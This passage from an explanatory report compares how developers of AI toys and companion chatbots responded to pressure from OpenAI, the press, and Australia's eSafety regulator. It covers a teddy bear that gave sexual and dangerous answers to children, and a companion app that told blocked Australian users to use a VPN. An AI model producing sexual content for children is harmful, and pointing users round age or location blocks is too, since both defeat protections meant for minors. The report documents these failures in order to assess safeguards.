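OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported on 20 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy earlier that week for violating its policies. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said its rules against endangering or sexualising minors applied to every developer using its API, and that it monitored and enforced them. The suspension came after PIRG's report, so OpenAI's monitoring had either missed the bear's conversations or not yet led to a suspension.

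FoloToy responded by withdrawing the bear and the rest of its AI toys. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported on 19 November that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, had told CNN the company was conducting an internal safety audit.

FoloToy later switched the bear, Kumma, to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to an AFP report citing FoloToy's website. Losing one provider had not kept FoloToy out of the market, because it could go to another. A careless developer could likewise choose a provider that scrutinizes its customers less.

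In this case the product improved, judging by PIRG's 2026 tests. The improvement could have come from the new chatbot, safeguards FoloToy added after its audit, or both, and a test of the finished toy can't separate their effects.

### What four companion apps changed in Australia

By the time eSafety published the four companion app companies' answers to its notices in March 2026, all four had changed what they offered Australians or how their apps worked.

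Chub AI blocked access from Australia on 1 October 2025, after eSafety had begun asking about its protections for children but before the notices of 16 October. The company said it had already blocked explicit companions for Australian users in July. But when those users searched for some companions, they saw a message that the law restricted the content, along with the words "Please use a VPN". A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country, so it can defeat this kind of block and potentially the later block on the whole service.

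Character.AI ended its chat service for Australians under 18 in early 2026 and introduced age checks. This probably affected many more children than Chub AI's departure. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, compared with 0.4% for Chub AI. Character.AI was also working on a way to detect negative emotions and step in during a crisis.

As of 8 March 2026, Chai no longer let people in Australia chat without a paid subscription. The cost may deter some children, but a subscription is not an age check. Chai also upgraded its system for user reports and was already introducing a redirection system.

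Nomi added a hidden instruction to every companion, telling it to reject child sexual exploitation and not to encourage self-harm. Such an instruction takes little effort to add and applies even where no filter checks the replies, but it works only if the model follows it. Nomi also reported changing its age checks and its detection of abuse and self-harm material.

eSafety did not test any of these changes, and its list includes improvements that the companies only intended to make. The notices may not have been the main cause either, because stricter rules were about to take effect.

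### Legal duties of the app's developer

The notices required the companies to answer questions. The duty to have safeguards comes from Australia's online safety codes and standards, which cover unlawful material and material unsuitable for children. The last of the codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026.

Companion services must now check users' ages before giving access to the features most likely to produce material such as pornography. Medium-risk services without age checks need extra protections for children. The duties also include prompt moderation, clear ways to report problems and get help, and regular testing with documented results. eSafety can ask the Federal Court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

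These duties apply even if another company made the model. eSafety accepts that a service using someone else's model may not know what data the model was trained on. But the service can still filter users' messages and the model's replies, and eSafety holds it responsible for doing so.

The codes also put pressure on app stores, which had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their obligations. In February, Apple announced stricter age checks in Australia for downloading apps rated 18+. Store checks could protect children from many apps at once, including those whose developers do nothing, if the apps are rated correctly.

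California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, also places its duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Since 1 January 2026, that company has had to tell users they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person. It must also publish and follow a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. It must remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the garden shop's chatbot.

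The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently from how this field usually does. It means a company that sells an AI system under its own name, even if the company rents the model. Since 2 August 2026, these providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The 2026 amendments banned "nudification" apps from 2 December and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The makers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

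### Which kind of pressure works?

The table compares the best-documented cases by the kind of pressure on the developer.

| Pressure | Developers | Response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Makers of 282 iPhone apps | 28% counted as fixed | Some had only rejected an expired token |
| Private disclosure | Makers of eight website plugins | The most popular plugin's maker fixed the flaw | The other seven had not removed it when the study appeared |
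| Public exposure | Alilo, maker of a toy bunny | Promised a rigorous review | The bunny gave explicit answers again a year later |
| Public exposure and loss of access | FoloToy | Withdrew its toys, then used another platform | The bear did better in the next tests |
| Regulator's questions and legal notices | Four companion apps | One left the country before the notices, and three changed or promised to change safeguards after them | eSafety ran no tests |

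FoloToy and Alilo are the closest comparison, because PIRG criticised both companies' toys for sexual content in 2025 and tested them again in 2026. FoloToy, which lost its provider, improved its toy, while Alilo, which promised a review, did not. This fits the idea that developers respond more when they have something to lose. But two toys are too few to establish it, and FoloToy might have improved its bear because of the bad publicity alone.

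Private disclosure is the easiest form of pressure for developers to ignore, because their customers may never hear about the problem. It can still protect many people if it reaches the developer of a widely used product, as it did with the most popular website plugin.

Regulators can use legal notices to learn about safeguards that outsiders can't see, and the possibility of a large fine gives a company a reason to act on the findings. Regulatory pressure can also lead a company to leave a country, as Chub AI did before the notices arrived. A small app with few users in a country may find it cheaper to block them than to build age checks and filters.

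These cases weren't chosen at random. Researchers contacted developers whose products had failed their tests, the press covered an especially shocking toy, and eSafety picked services popular with children. The table doesn't include developers who quietly fixed a problem after a customer complained, or who ignored the complaint.

Withdrawal can also look like improvement. Many servers were unreachable in Gao and colleagues' retest, but the services may only have moved. Chub AI's departure from Australia reduced the risk to children there without requiring the company to add any filters, and users in other countries could still be talking to the same unchecked models.
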